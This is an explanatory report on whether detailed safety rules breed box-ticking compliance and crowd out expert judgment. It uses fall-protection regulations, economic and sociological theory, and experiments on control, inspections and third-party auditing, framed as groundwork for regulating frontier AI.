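# Box-Ticking Compliance and Safety Judgment: What Detailed Rules Do to Safety, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

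## What box-ticking compliance is and why it is disputed

Box-ticking compliance means producing evidence that one has followed a rule without doing what the rule was for. A foreman who signs the weekly scaffold report in the site office, without climbing the scaffold, is box-ticking. An auditor will later find the report on file, but nobody has learned whether the scaffold is sound.

Critics of detailed safety rules contrast box-ticking with safety judgment, which is the use of expertise to decide what a particular situation needs, including when no rule covers it. They argue, roughly, that detailed rules produce box-ticking and crowd out judgment. In their view, firms and inspectors put their effort into proving compliance, the people who understand the hazard lose the time and standing to act on what they know, and the work gets no safer or even more dangerous. The charge is common enough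 that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on regulating advanced AI, lists a "box-ticking attitude" among the ordinary drawbacks of specific rules. Some opponents of this view think the rules save lives, and others think the paperwork has a different cause.

### One hazard under four kinds of rule

Much of the argument depends on what kind of rule people have in mind. The differences are easiest to see with a single hazard, such as falls from height.

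A prescriptive rule states the specific measure to take. For example, the eCFR's *Fall protection systems criteria and practices* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations) requires the top edge of any guardrail on an American construction site to stand 42 inches above the working surface, give or take 3 inches. The rail must bear a force of 200 pounds near the top edge, outward or downward, and may not sag below 39 inches under the downward load. Steel banding may not be used as a top rail. To check the rail, an inspector needs a tape measure and some way of pushing on it. Two inspectors who check the same rail should reach the same answer, and the employer can know that answer before they arrive. Outside construction, *29 CFR 1910 Subpart D* gives American employers a choice. With some exceptions, they must protect anyone on a surface with an open edge 4 feet or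 more above the next level by a guardrail, a safety net or personal gear such as a harness. The inspector then checks whether one of these is in place.

Goal-based regulation states the result and leaves the method to the firm. In Britain, *The Work at Height Regulations 2005* require employers to take "suitable and sufficient measures to prevent, so far as is reasonably practicable," any fall liable to cause injury. Under British law, "reasonably practicable" means that the employer must reduce the risk unless the cost and trouble of doing so would be grossly out of proportion to it. The inspector must therefore judge the particular roof and job, and a guardrail of the correct height may not be enough. Employers must also avoid work at height wherever they can reasonably do the job some other way, so the inspector may ask why a worker is on the roof clearing gutters when he could have used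 a long pole from the ground. Schuett and colleagues use driving to make the same contrast. Police can enforce a limit of 70 miles an hour almost mechanically, but if drivers are told only to keep to a reasonable speed, someone must decide case by case what was reasonable.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to write, follow and review its own plan for controlling hazards. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage at which government intervenes. Management-based rules apply while the firm is planning. Technology-based rules, their term for prescriptive rules, apply while it is acting. Performance-based rules, which are similar to goal-based rules, apply to the results.

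On three kinds of job (work at the advancing edge of a new floor or roof, the erection of precast concrete, and house building), the American construction rule lets an employer write a fall protection plan instead of using rails, nets and harnesses, if the employer can show that these are infeasible or would increase the danger. A qualified person must prepare the plan for that site. It must explain why the usual equipment will not work, discuss what else might reduce the danger, mark each place where the usual equipment is missing, and identify the workers who may go there. After a fall or a near miss, the employer must investigate and, if necessary, change the plan. The inspector therefore reads the plan, if there is one, before looking at the work, and checks whether it was written for this site or copied from another, whether the crew follows it, and whether anyone revised it after the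 last near miss.

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators mostly require one where a single failure could kill many people, as on an offshore platform, so this example about falls is hypothetical. Suppose a contractor had to submit a safety case before re-roofing a school. It would begin with the claim that nobody will fall a harmful distance from the roof during the eight-week job. It would then give the reasons (every open edge has a rail, the crew wears harnesses on the two days when the rail is down, and work stops in high wind) and support each with evidence, such as load tests, training records and wind readings from the site. An official would assess whether the evidence supports the reasons, whether the reasons are enough for the claim, and whether the contractor left anything out, such as the skylights.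 The official could also visit the roof to check that it matches the document. Schuett and colleagues count the duty to submit a safety case among the measures a regulator can impose in advance, along with licences and insurance. Unlike a management plan, which records what the firm will do, a safety case must include an argument that doing it is enough.

Real laws mix these forms. The British regulations, usually treated as a model of the goal-based approach, also require new guard-rails on construction sites to be at least 950 millimetres high, with no gap wider than 470 millimetres beneath them. The American guardrail rule specifies dimensions in inches, but it also includes a strength test that many different designs can pass. Comparing a "prescriptive" country with a "goal-based" one therefore means comparing two mixtures, and a difference in their accident rates will not show which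 kind of rule caused it.

### Inspection, audit and inquiry

Outsiders check on safety in three ways, and the box-ticking thesis is in part a complaint about one of them, the audit.

Inspectors look at the hazard directly. For most of the twentieth century, American officials stood in meat plants and examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method that Coglianese and Lazer report was commonly called "poke and sniff". Seeing the meat itself is a great advantage, but microbes are hard to see or smell. In most industries, though, officials do not stay in the plant all day, so an inspector learns only what was true on the day of the visit.

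An auditor examines a firm's system for controlling a hazard, mostly through the records the system produces. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry firms to run such a system, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The firm identifies where contamination could enter its process, picks the points at which it can control the danger, sets a limit for each point, monitors the limits, corrects any breach and records all of it. Officials may review the plan and all related records. They may also take samples and make their own measurements, so the line between audit and inspection is not sharp, but most of what they can examine is now paperwork.

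The scaffold shows how an inspection and an audit can give different results. In Britain nobody may use a construction platform with a possible fall of 2 metres or more unless a competent person has inspected it in the previous seven days, and that person must write a report before the end of the working period. An inspector checks the scaffold itself, for example by shaking the rail. An auditor checks the reports, and can confirm that a twelve-week job has all twelve without seeing the scaffold. If the foreman filled them in at his desk without inspecting the scaffold, he will still pass the audit. A good auditor knows this and also inspects a scaffold or two.

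Accident investigators start from a known harm and work backwards. They usually have far more time than any inspector, along with internal documents and sworn witnesses, and they find things that inspections and audits would have missed. But because they know the outcome, warnings that looked ordinary at the time seem obvious to them. They also study only the places where something went wrong. If they find shelves of empty safety paperwork at a firm whose plant exploded, that is weak evidence that the paperwork contributed to the explosion until someone has checked similar firms whose plants did not explode.

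### What the thesis claims

Critics of box-ticking often combine three separate claims, and a reasonable person could accept any one and reject the others.

The paper-only claim is that firms satisfy detailed rules in their records without changing the work itself. Testing this requires comparing the records with the work, for example by checking a scaffold against its inspection record. Surveys in which workers call the paperwork pointless are a poor substitute, because a form that workers find pointless may still catch errors.

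The displacement claim is that rules take time and authority away from experts. A site engineer might spend the morning updating the fall protection plan and never reach the roof, or she might see that a rail is in the wrong place and find that nobody will move it because its position meets the rule. Researchers can test the claim by looking at how experts spend their hours and who makes the final decisions. They can also run experiments that let some people decide freely and require others to follow a procedure, then compare how they do. Explaining how rules could have this effect requires theory.

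The accident claim is that more people get hurt as a result. Testing it requires comparing counts of injuries and deaths. The best comparisons come from natural experiments, in which an event or rule change outside the researcher's control separates otherwise similar workplaces. Critics also have to say what they are comparing the rule with. A detailed rule might do worse than a goal-based rule at a competent firm but much better than no rule at all.

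Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. The scaffold the foreman never climbed may be sound, in which case his false report is dishonest and wasteful but no one falls. A rule may override an expert and still prevent deaths, if the expert was tired or wrong that day. If accidents follow a rule because the firm ignored it, they are hardly evidence against the rule. Much of what people cite for the thesis is good evidence of empty paperwork, but they treat it as evidence about deaths.

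### The two rival views

Defenders of detailed rules start with firms that neglect safety. Coglianese and Lazer give the standard reason for regulating at all, which is that private firms tend to produce too little of goods such as worker safety when left to themselves. Defenders say that, contrary to what critics assume, the safety engineer in such a firm has no authority for a rule to take away. She has already asked for guardrails and been told that the schedule does not allow them. A rule with a number in it is her best argument, because the firm can dispute for months what "suitable and sufficient" means but not whether a guardrail is 42 inches high. Schuett and colleagues, who favour starting with broad principles for AI, concede that specific rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce. Defenders can grant that some rules are foolish and some records empty and still hold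 that the rules save lives on balance. Their view would be hard to sustain if deaths fell no faster in workplaces that came under strict rules than in similar workplaces that did not.

The other rival view accepts the critics' description of the paperwork but explains it differently. On this account, people write things down because an auditor, a court, an insurer or an inquiry looking for the person at fault may later ask for proof. They would still ask under a flexible rule, and might want more proof, since a firm that chooses its own method has to show that the choice was sensible. The regulations above offer some support for this view. The American guardrail provisions, the most prescriptive of them, require documentation only under the flexible exception, which lets the employer depart from the standard equipment. Similarly, employers must test a safety net by dropping a 400-pound bag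 of sand into it, but if they can demonstrate that the test is unreasonable, a competent person may certify the net in writing instead. HACCP lets meat firms choose their own limits and methods, but Coglianese and Lazer note that it still imposes "extensive record-keeping requirements".

This evidence shows where the law requires paperwork, but not how much firms produce or why they produce more than the law requires. Critics of detailed rules can also reply that the American fall protection plan lets the employer decide how to control the hazard but regulates the document closely, in ten numbered provisions, so the paperwork may still come from prescription. If they are right, lawmakers could eliminate much of the paperwork by cutting the provisions about documents. On the rival view, the paperwork would return under another name, because outsiders who cannot see the hazard will always want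 something to read.

The two rival views are compatible with each other and with the paper-only claim, but they lead to different advice. Someone who holds that rules rescue workers from neglectful firms will resist loosening them. Those who think the problem is auditing and blame may not care what form the rule takes, and may want fewer audits, more inspectors on roofs, or inquiries that do not end in prosecution.

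### Why frontier AI raises the question now

Governments are now deciding how detailed the first binding rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, should be. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the European Commission has been able to enforce its own rules since August. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a coming fight in Congress over whether to go beyond a voluntary accord. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law, that rules introduced too early may entrench measures that do not work, while rules introduced late leave the public exposed. They also observe that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. This supports the box-ticking thesis, but defenders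 of rules can reply that these are the companies the rules are meant to restrain.

This report begins with theory and experiments on control and discretion, which bear mainly on displacement. It then turns to fieldwork in firms, inspectorates and airlines, which shows what people at work do with rules. Inquiries into accidents on an oil rig, in a tower block and in a hospital are the most vivid evidence, but death statistics from mining and other hazardous work test more directly whether rules cause or prevent deaths. All of this is needed before considering how AI companies have behaved under safety policies they wrote themselves, and what would change if the details were set by law.

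## How detailed rules could displace judgment, in theory

The claim that detailed rules displace judgment needs a mechanism. If the law tells a firm to check its guardrails every week, the site engineer could do that and still think just as much about the skylights. Economists, sociologists and lawyers have proposed several reasons why she might not. Critics of box-ticking often conflate these reasons, but the reasons call for different remedies, and some have little to do with how detailed the rule is.

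### Effort moves to what someone measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. In the model both sides can be right, because pay for results increases effort and also directs it toward the duties that are measured.

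Suppose the employer can measure one duty accurately and another not at all. The best reward for a little more effort on the measured duty is then B₁ − k × B₂, where B₁ is the value of that effort, B₂ is the value of the same effort on the unmeasured duty, and k is how much effort on the unmeasured duty each unit of measured effort displaces. If the duties do not compete, k is zero and the worker should receive the full value of the measured work. The more they compete, the smaller the reward should be, and it can fall below zero.

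Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an extreme case in which a homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure his attention to detail. They assume that a job done without such attention is worthless, even if it is finished on time, and that the builder finds both kinds of effort equally tiring. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee with no bonus.

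This result depends on two assumptions that matter for safety. The first is that the builder will do a fair amount of work for a flat fee, because he does not mind working up to a point. A builder who does nothing without a bonus will do nothing for a flat fee, and a neglectful firm is much like him. The second is that the duties compete. If a compulsory check gets the engineer up onto the scaffold, where she notices things that are not on the form, k is negative and the check deserves a larger reward than its own value would justify. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teachers. Where teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger.

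Their model concerns pay, and a safety rule works somewhat differently. A fine for doing fewer than 24 hours of checks gives nobody a reason to do a 25th, so it increases effort on checks only up to the minimum. The model also implies a remedy, which is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A firm that could afford both would hire a compliance officer for the measurable tasks and leave the rest to the engineer.

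### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the firm. Suppose a site's safety score is √d + 2√j, where d is the weekly hours staff spend on documented checks and j is the weekly hours they spend on judgment, such as walking the site or questioning a plan. The square roots mean each extra hour adds less than the one before, and the 2 means judgment matters more than checks at this site.

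A diligent firm with 40 hours to spend does best with 8 hours of checks and 32 of judgment, which scores 14.1. If a rule requires 24 hours of documented checks and the firm still has only 40 hours, it has 16 left for judgment, and its score drops to 12.9. The last hour of checks adds about 0.1 to the score, while another hour of judgment would have added about 0.25.

A neglectful firm that spends 4 hours in total scores 4.5 if it divides them as well as possible. The rule forces it up to 24 hours, and if it only meets the rule, it scores 4.9. It gives up what little judgment it used and works six times as long for a gain of 0.4, but it is safer. The same rule makes the other firm less safe because the two firms would have acted differently without it.

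The result depends on how firms respond. The diligent firm loses only because its hours are fixed. If it hires more people and keeps its 32 hours of judgment alongside the 24 hours of checks, its score rises to 16.2. A neglectful firm that keeps its few hours of judgment and adds the checks reaches 8.5. A lighter rule can also do more damage than a heavy one. If the law asks for only 8 hours of checks, the diligent firm carries on as before, but a neglectful firm that treats the checks as its whole duty falls from 4.5 to 2.8. A bad firm that stops thinking once it has done its checks may be more dangerous than the case critics usually worry about, in which rules make a good firm worse.

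With these numbers, the 24-hour rule raises the average score only if there are more than about three neglectful firms for every diligent one. The average is a rough guide to whether the rule is worth having, since accidents may cluster at the bottom of the scale, where a small gain could save more lives than a larger one higher up.

### Paper structures that leave the work alone

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations acquire departments, policies and procedures because courts, funders, professions and the public think a proper organisation has them, whether or not these help with the work. Having them brings standing, money and a better chance of survival.

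General rules often do not fit particular cases. Meyer and Rowan's examples are an official curriculum that does not suit the pupils in the room and a conventional treatment that makes little sense for a given patient. An organisation would do its work badly if it enforced every such rule, but would lose its standing if it openly dropped them. So it keeps the formal structure and lets daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid looking too closely, and inspection becomes ceremonial.

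Decoupling explains well why a foreman writes a scaffold report without climbing the scaffold, but it explains the displacement of judgment poorly, because professionals in a decoupled organisation still use their judgment behind the paperwork. Their colleagues value people who can get things done despite the formal rules. The danger to safety comes instead from what managers stop finding out. Meyer and Rowan claim, for instance, that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. They take no position on whether such organisations do better or worse overall, and they propose tests of their theory but don't run any.

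Lawyers and sociologists of law have applied similar ideas to corporate compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers had to decide for themselves what counted as discrimination and how to measure their own compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from the podcast Talking About Organizations. Edelman (2016) argues that many of the policies they created were largely symbolic, and that courts deferred to them anyway.

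*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, which Krawiec wrote after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, describes how legal penalties can create the same problem. In many fields, American law reduces or removes a firm's liability if it can show that it had "effective" internal compliance structures, such as codes of conduct. Courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a programme really was effective, especially after something has gone wrong, and its outward signs are "easily mimicked". A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore practise cosmetic compliance, setting up policies and offices that satisfy outsiders and reduce its penalty but leave its conduct unchanged. Krawiec grants that most managers are probably sincere, but sincere firms also add costly structures they may not need. Some employee of any large organisation will eventually break the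 law, and the firm then faces harsher treatment if its programme is thinner than its competitors'.

This evidence is awkward for the thesis about detailed rules. Edelman and Krawiec trace empty compliance structures to law that is vague or that lets firms help decide what it means, which is close to what critics of prescription often recommend. The critics can reply that once courts accept a standard list of signs of compliance, the vague law has in effect become a prescriptive one drafted by compliance consultants. The federal sentencing guidelines that Krawiec discusses ask for a programme that is "reasonably designed", and then list the minimum steps that a firm must have taken.

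### Writing things down in case of blame

An engineer who departs from a procedure takes a personal risk that she could reduce by following it. Suppose the procedure carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of an accident and her own method a 1 in 1,000 chance. After an accident, an inquiry would blame her one time in ten if she had followed the procedure, and nine times in ten if she had not. Her own method halves the chance of an accident but makes her more than four times as likely to be blamed for one. If she wants to keep her job, she will follow the procedure and keep a signed record that she did.

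The procedure could come from the firm, an insurer or a consultant just as well as from a government. Organisations face the same pressure. Meyer and Rowan observe that using accepted techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", whether or not the techniques work.

A flexible rule may add to the pressure, since the engineer has to defend a method she chose herself. But a long code gives an inquiry more breaches to find, and every missing signature is a possible charge. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

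### Motivation and the audit trail

The economist Bruno Frey argued that outside control can weaken intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a job well for its own sake. An engineer who checks the skylights because she cares about the crew may take a compulsory daily log as a sign that nobody trusts her, and stop doing anything that isn't on it. This could happen even if the log took two minutes, so the problem is separate from the competition for her time. In the worked example, it would add to the diligent firm's loss. If the engineers still did their 24 hours of checks but cut the time they spent on judgment from 16 hours to 9, the score would fall from 12.9 to 10.9.

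Control also stops people from slacking, so its net effect depends on how much goodwill they had to begin with. A rule can't weaken a manager's motivation much if he never cared about the skylights. The effect also depends on how people see the control. The engineer who has been asking for guardrails for a year may well feel supported by the rule. Laboratory tests of control can separate these effects better than argument can.

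Auditing could change the work in another way, because auditors need evidence and some good work leaves none. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued that organisations under audit tend to reshape their work so that an auditor can follow it. The engineer who used to wander around the site looking for trouble might instead check twelve fixed points and photograph each one. She would miss any problems between the points, although on a tired day the fixed points may catch something that wandering would have missed. Her checks and photographs would be genuine, so an auditor who compared her records with the site would find nothing wrong. That makes this change harder to detect than the foreman's false report.

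### When a precise rule beats a broad standard

Precise rules have drawbacks, but broad ones may not work better. Lawyers call a broad test such as "reasonable care" a standard, and they have long argued over when to use one instead of a precise rule.

Diver's main example in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* was the American rule that grounded commercial pilots at 60. He compared three versions of it. The first bars anyone from flying commercially after their sixtieth birthday, the second bars anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, and the third uses long tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. Diver asked of each version whether everyone would read the words the same way (transparency), whether people could apply it without much effort (accessibility), and whether it would produce the results the lawmaker wants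 (congruence).

No version is best on every count. Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds safe pilots and may leave unsafe ones in the air. "Unreasonable risk" seems to fit the purpose, but people will interpret it differently, so in practice it may miss the purpose too. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would take a great deal of work. Attempts to fix a version tend to bring back one of these faults. If the lawmaker exempts especially robust 60-year-olds, for example, someone has to define "robust".

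Diver concluded that a more precise rule may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication". That is, the rulemaker's mistakes may replace those of the people who would have used their judgment. Much of the dispute over box-ticking is about this tradeoff. Critics tend to count cases where the rule was wrong and the expert was right, while defenders tend to count cases where the person on the spot, expert or not, was wrong. Both groups can be describing real cases, so what matters is how many there are of each.

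According to Diver, precise rules work well when people can easily hide a violation, as with the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, when officials handle many cases, and when inspectors work far from any supervisor, as in workplace safety. They work badly when conditions vary and a wrong classification does serious damage. The same discharge of a pollutant, for instance, can do far more harm in one stream than in another. Officials can amend a bad rule, but that is costly, and the losses continue until they finish. Diver distrusted generalisations beyond this, since the right degree of precision depends on who writes the rule, who enforces it and who has to obey it.

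Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. With a rule, the lawmaker works out what the law requires before anyone acts. With a standard, people must estimate what it requires when they act, and a court decides afterwards. Suppose it costs a million dollars to work out how high a guardrail should be. Spread over a million guardrails, the study costs a dollar each, and employers don't have to repeat it. If only ten sites ever face the hazard, the same study is a waste of money. People are also more likely to do what the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

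Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. The 42-inch requirement is a simple rule, and Diver's tables are a complicated one. A standard can be complicated too, if a court weighs twenty factors to decide what was reasonable. So a critic of "detailed rules" may be objecting to decisions made in advance or to complexity. If the objection is to complexity, a simpler rule may be a better fix than a standard.

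### Predictions

The worked example gave judgment twice the weight of checks, but for some hazards checks deserve more weight. People have long understood the danger of an unguarded edge, and a written check captures most of what they need to know about it. If the score for such a hazard is 2√d + √j, the diligent firm chooses 32 hours of checks even without the 24-hour rule, so the rule leaves its score at 14.1. The rule raises the neglectful firm's score from 4.5 to 9.8.

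Detailed rules should therefore help most where hazards are stable, known and neglected, and do the most harm where hazards change fast and experts are already diligent. In the second case, the required checks go out of date and take up time the experts were using well. Where a stable hazard already gets proper attention, a rule should change little except the firm's costs. The effect is unclear in theory when a hazard is both changing and neglected, because a poor rule may be better than none but may also give a careless firm an excuse to stop looking.

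Researchers can test this with injury records. After a strict rule takes effect, injuries should fall furthest at the firms that were doing least about safety beforehand. The test needs a comparison group, because a firm that has just had an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway. If checks and judgment compete for the same hours, hazards the rule doesn't cover should get worse, mainly at firms that hired no extra staff. If the checks instead bring engineers closer to the work, those hazards should become less dangerous too.

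The explanations for paperwork also make different predictions. If firms merely decouple their records from their practice, the records will improve while their experts go on deciding as before. If blame and auditing drive the paperwork, a country that replaces prescriptive rules with goal-based ones but leaves its courts and auditors unchanged should end up with about as much paperwork as before. If control reduces motivation, people should do less of the work that no rule requires, even where the rules they must follow take almost no time.

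## What experiments on control, discretion, audits and checklists found

The prediction about motivation is the easiest of these to test in a laboratory, because an experimenter can impose a rule that takes no time to obey. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had university students in Zurich play a game for real money. One player, the principal, first chose whether to require a minimum gift from the other, the agent. The agent had 120 points and could give the principal any number of them, subject to that minimum if there was one. The principal got two points for every point the agent gave up.

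About 70 agents played each of three versions, which differed only in the size of the minimum. With a minimum of 5 points, agents gave 25.1 points on average if the principal left them free and 12.2 if the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, they were nearly the same, at 26.7 and 25.4. Most principals seem to have expected low minimums to reduce what agents gave, since fewer than three in ten imposed a minimum of 5 or 10.

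The smallest required minimum reduced giving the most, much as the light rule did the most damage in the worked example when a firm treated it as its whole duty. Agents who would have given nothing now gave 5, but many generous agents cut their gifts by larger amounts. Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which they set a minimum of 10 themselves. Agents then gave much more than they did when the principal had chosen the same minimum, apparently because they resented the principal's distrust rather than the limit itself. A safety statute that binds every builder in the country is more like the experimenters' minimum, while a daily log that a manager imposes on one crew is more like the principal's.

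Later results were weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions four times with 476 students. Many agents again gave less under control, but the loss usually did not exceed what the minimum gained from selfish agents, so control rarely backfired overall. They also asked the students how hard they would work in imaginary jobs with and without close supervision, and the answers showed little sign of the effect. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. In another variant of the game, the minimum applied to both players, and the hidden cost disappeared. A site manager who has to wear a harness like everyone else might get a similar benefit.

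These games isolate motivation well, but they leave out most other features of safety work. The agent has only one thing to do, so a required task cannot crowd out a more useful one. Nobody has any expertise, and the right action is never in doubt. The players are strangers who meet once, whereas an engineer may work under the same rule for years and come to think of it as normal. The games show that control can reduce goodwill, though the replications suggest that the average reduction is small.

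### Discretion over inspections and purchases

Experiments in real organisations can test the displacement claim more directly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the Pollution Control Board requires factories to install equipment to clean their emissions, and sends inspectors to check that they run it. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the Board on two trials. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, gives the sample as 900 plants, mostly small and medium-sized, in and around Ahmedabad and Surat in its summary *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*.

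In the inspection trial, the researchers randomly chose plants for extra visits. 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations that paid for part of the work, reports that recently retired Board staff made these visits, raising the annual number per plant from about two to four. The plants that got extra visits received more citations for violations, but their pollution hardly fell. According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' plain-language account in Microeconomic Insights, the main change was that some plants that would have been just above the legal limit moved to just below it.

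Box-ticking is part of the explanation. Nearly all the plants had installed the equipment that the rule named, and it worked well when they ran it, but many did not run it. An inspector can see a filter on any visit but has to measure what comes out of the chimney to find out whether the plant uses it, and the Board estimated a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of checks lasting about thirty minutes each.

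The other part concerns penalties. The Board could close a plant, but did so only when pollution was far above the limit. Microeconomic Insights compares this to a police force that impounds the car of one in a hundred speeding drivers, so only people driving 100 miles an hour have anything to fear. The extra visits found many more plants at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, because the Board was already visiting the worst plants.

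*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) used the trial's results to estimate a model of how the Board and the plants respond to each other. When the Board chose where to go, half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the model, inspections that the Board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. A rule requiring a set number of visits to every plant each year would therefore waste much of what the inspectors know.

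This is decent but qualified evidence for safety judgment. The factor of three comes from a simulation, because the researchers did not randomly vary how much discretion officials had. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board had poor information about pollution, so its judgment was better than chance but not especially good. The discretion also belonged to the regulator's own staff, whereas critics of detailed rules usually want to give it to the regulated firm. In this study, the firms' managers often chose not to run equipment that would have cut pollution sharply.

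A later trial in Surat comes closer to testing the form of the rule. Microeconomic Insights had proposed monitors that send pollution readings to the regulator continuously, along with smaller and more certain penalties, perhaps through a market in emissions permits. The Board tried this, and *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Plants with continuous monitors were randomly assigned either to stay under the equipment rules or to join a market, where they could cut emissions however they liked but had to hold permits for whatever they emitted. The market plants emitted 20 to 30 percent less, at lower cost.

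Goal-based regulation outperformed prescription in that trial, but flexibility may not explain the whole difference, because the market plants also faced a steadier financial penalty. The result also depended on metering, which lets a regulator add up the particles leaving a chimney every day. No meter can measure an oil company's chance of a blowout, and a firm can use a bad method of control for decades without finding out. Where nobody can measure the result, a regulator that lets a firm choose its own method has to trust what the firm says about itself.

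*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that gave more discretion to the people doing the work. It covered about 600 officials in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan, who buy ordinary supplies such as paper and pens for government offices. A separate audit office must check the paperwork and approve each purchase before releasing the money. The researchers randomly assigned officials to receive more autonomy, offers of bonuses for good value, both, or neither.

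Autonomy alone cut the prices officials paid by about 9 percent, with no loss of quality. Bonuses alone did little. The gain from autonomy came mostly where the audit office tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. There, officials with more freedom spent more time on purchasing and got lower prices. Where the auditors were prompt, autonomy made little difference and bonuses worked better.

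The details do not fit a simple contrast between rules and discretion. The officials gained discretion in the form of more cash they could spend without advance approval, but they also got a fixed list of the documents the audit office could ask for. Auditors had previously been able to demand more papers as they saw fit. The detailed list protected the officials because it bound the auditors. A site engineer might similarly welcome a rule that specifies exactly what a fall protection plan must contain and forbids anyone to ask for more.

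Buying stationery is much less dangerous than running a refinery. The worst an official could do with his new freedom was overpay or steal, and the researchers could see the price of every item. If one purchase in ten thousand had killed someone, a trial of 600 officials would have been far too small to show whether autonomy made such deaths more or less likely. The trial does show that prior checks can cost more than they save, even in a government with a serious corruption problem, and that whether they do depends on the checker as well as the person checked.

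### Who pays the auditor

The other Gujarat trial is the most direct test of cosmetic auditing. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to get a yearly audit from a private firm, which measured their emissions and sent a report to the Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team remeasured the same chimneys at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings came to that team's measurements.

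Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the standard for particles in the air, while the second team found that 59 percent did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would let their clients pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors.

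The plants' average emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had been furthest above the limit. The extra inspections had not led those plants to cut their emissions. The average effect was modest, but it came without a new emissions limit or new equipment. 3ie reports that the Board began changing its regulations to make audits independent.

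This trial supports the rival view that paperwork becomes meaningless because of how auditing works. It kept the same rule, form and standard, but changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone checked the result. The old reports were false in the same way as the foreman's scaffold report, and the remedy did not change the amount of paperwork. Loosening the emission standard in response to the 7 percent figure would have addressed the wrong problem.

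Because the researchers made all the changes together, the trial cannot show whether central payment alone would have worked. This matters in practice because paying auditors from a pool is cheap and repeating measurements is not. The repeat measurements also required something that could be measured twice, in this case a chimney. Two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a chemical firm's emergency plan is good enough, and a regulator who pays auditors for agreeing with each other may get safe, conventional opinions. Independence should still help with such judgments, though the trial did not measure how much, because a client can dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome opinion as easily as for an unwelcome number.

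### Random workplace inspections in California

Pollution mostly harms outsiders, so the Gujarat factories had less reason to care about it than employers have to care about injuries to their own staff. Evidence on injuries comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency picked some firms in hazardous industries for inspection at random, which let researchers treat the inspections as an experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but did not.

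Injury claims fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of those injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often. Any count based on claims could also fall because firms learned to hide injuries after an inspection. But a cut hand is easier to hide than an amputation, so hiding should reduce the number of claims by more than their cost, and here the cost fell by more.

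If inspectors who enforce detailed rules drove out the judgment that kept workers safe, injuries at the inspected firms should have risen, or at least not fallen. They fell, which is evidence against the accident claim for ordinary injuries. It is weaker evidence about the form of the rules. All 818 workplaces were under the same Californian law, which includes many prescriptive rules and also requires employers to keep a written programme for preventing injuries. The study therefore compared the same rules with and without an inspection, and it cannot show what inspectors would have achieved with a goal-based code.

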